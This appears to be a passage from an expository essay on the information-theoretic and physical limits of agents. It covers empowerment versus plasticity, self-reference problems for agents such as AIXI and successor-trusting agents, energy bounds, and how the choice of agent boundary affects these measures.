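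For a particular agent and environment, empowerment measures how much the agent's actions influence its observations. Plasticity measures how much its observations influence its actions. Both rely on directed information, which for empowerment is

I(A→O) = Σ I(A₁…A_i; O_i | O₁…O_(i−1)).

Each term is the information that the actions so far add about the next observation, given the earlier observations. Because of the symmetry, an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa.

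For example, if Alice and Bob play poker, each is the other's environment. The more chips Alice has, the more bets she can choose from. This increases her power to influence Bob, and it equally increases how much he can be influenced.

Empowerment and plasticity over the same period add up to the mutual information between the sequence of actions and the sequence of observations. If each action and each observation is one bit, an agent has at most 100 bits to divide between empowerment and plasticity over 100 steps. Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse learns as much as possible but controls nothing. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new by looking at it.

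The working draft *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) gives a similar limit for a shared interface. If everything that links actions and observations passes through a record of at most b bits, the two influences add up to at most b bits.

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. Their definitions are symmetric between agent and environment, so the environment of any such agent has both as well and would also count as an agent. They also find that every agent has zero plasticity in a known deterministic environment, because its actions fix all its observations. Csaky assumes uncertainty about the initial state, which makes even a deterministic world unpredictable. So whether something counts as an agent may depend on what we assume is known about its world.

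### Physics does not distinguish agents

On one view, agents obey the same limits as other subsystems because nothing in physics could exempt them. Biehl argues that if the laws of physics are the same everywhere, they are the same in a volume of space whether or not it contains a person. In one of Orseau and Ring's models, the agent is an ordinary tape in the machine that computes its world. The data-processing inequality and the counting argument also support this view, since they apply to any agent unless one of their assumptions fails.

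This answer is convincing about what agents can't do, but Biehl also points out that it doesn't explain what makes them different from other physical systems. Volumes of space that contain people are usually much more dangerous than those that don't, although the same laws apply in both.

### Self-reference gives agents extra limits

Agents can fail in ways that have no equivalent in objects such as rocks. Meulemans and colleagues point out that AIXI's guarantees no longer apply if its environment contains another AIXI. Orseau and Ring note that for any agent whose code is part of its environment, some environment gives that agent zero reward and every other agent full reward. Therefore, no agent can do as well as all others in every environment.

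MIRI's *New paper* (2014) summarises work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents that treat their own future versions as part of the environment. Suppose an agent has to press a button, but it doesn't matter when. Today's version proves that a later version will press it, so today's version does nothing. If every later version reasons in the same way, nobody ever presses the button. But if we prevent the agent from trusting its successors' proofs, it may be unable to justify even obviously safe changes to itself.

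These obstacles don't reduce the number of bits an agent can store or raise the energy it needs to erase one. Some depend on how the agent reasons. For example, a rule to press the button by Friday would solve the first problem. Others apply even without an agent, since Wolpert's inference devices can be as simple as a pair of spins.

The strongest argument for extra limits is that a forecast can change its own outcome, as the garden controller's forecast about the lawn does. But acting can also make prediction easier. Csaky shows that an agent can predict something perfectly by overwriting it, without learning anything about the hidden state of the world. For example, an agent without a sensor can't tell whether a door is open, but it can shut the door and then correctly predict that it will be shut.

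### Agents come closer to the same limits

Agents may differ from other subsystems in how close they come to the physical limits. The best evidence for this comes from control, where the bacteria that reverse direction come close to the limit in a simplified model, while a rock doesn't steer at all. Systems could also be compared by what share of their information about the environment is semantic, meaning that it helps them survive, and what share is wasted.

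But non-agents reach some limits exactly, as a black hole does with Bekenstein's bound, while AI chips remain far from Landauer's limit.

The hamburger example helps explain why an agent may stay far from the energy limit. Its one useful bit yields about 10^26 times as much energy as the minimum work needed to acquire it. A system that used a billion times that minimum would still gain almost half a million joules, so it would have little reason to become more efficient. We should expect agents to approach a limit only where getting closer helps them enough to justify the effort.

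### The limits are relative to a chosen description

The two-bit system is the clearest argument for this answer. The same event removes a bit of entropy, moves it or leaves the total unchanged, depending on what we count. The energy a measurement requires and the amount of semantic information also depend on where we draw the boundary between the agent and its environment. Description length normally depends on the choice of programming language, although Lewandowski and colleagues avoid an arbitrary choice by using the environment as the reference computer.

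However, a quantity can be relative without being arbitrary. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but it has a definite value in each case, and we can convert one value into the other. The equation for the two bits lets us do the same with entropy. Any drop in the environment's entropy must be matched by a rise in the agent's entropy or a drop in the information they share. Moving the boundary can leave a used memory out of the calculation, but it can't make the memory blank again.

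If we count everything as part of the agent, a limit on the whole can become trivial, as Wentworth feared for his own proposal. To compare agents, we need a boundary that leaves something outside, and we have to draw it the same way for each. For example, if we count a robot's external hard drive as part of its memory, we should also count a person's notebook as part of theirs.
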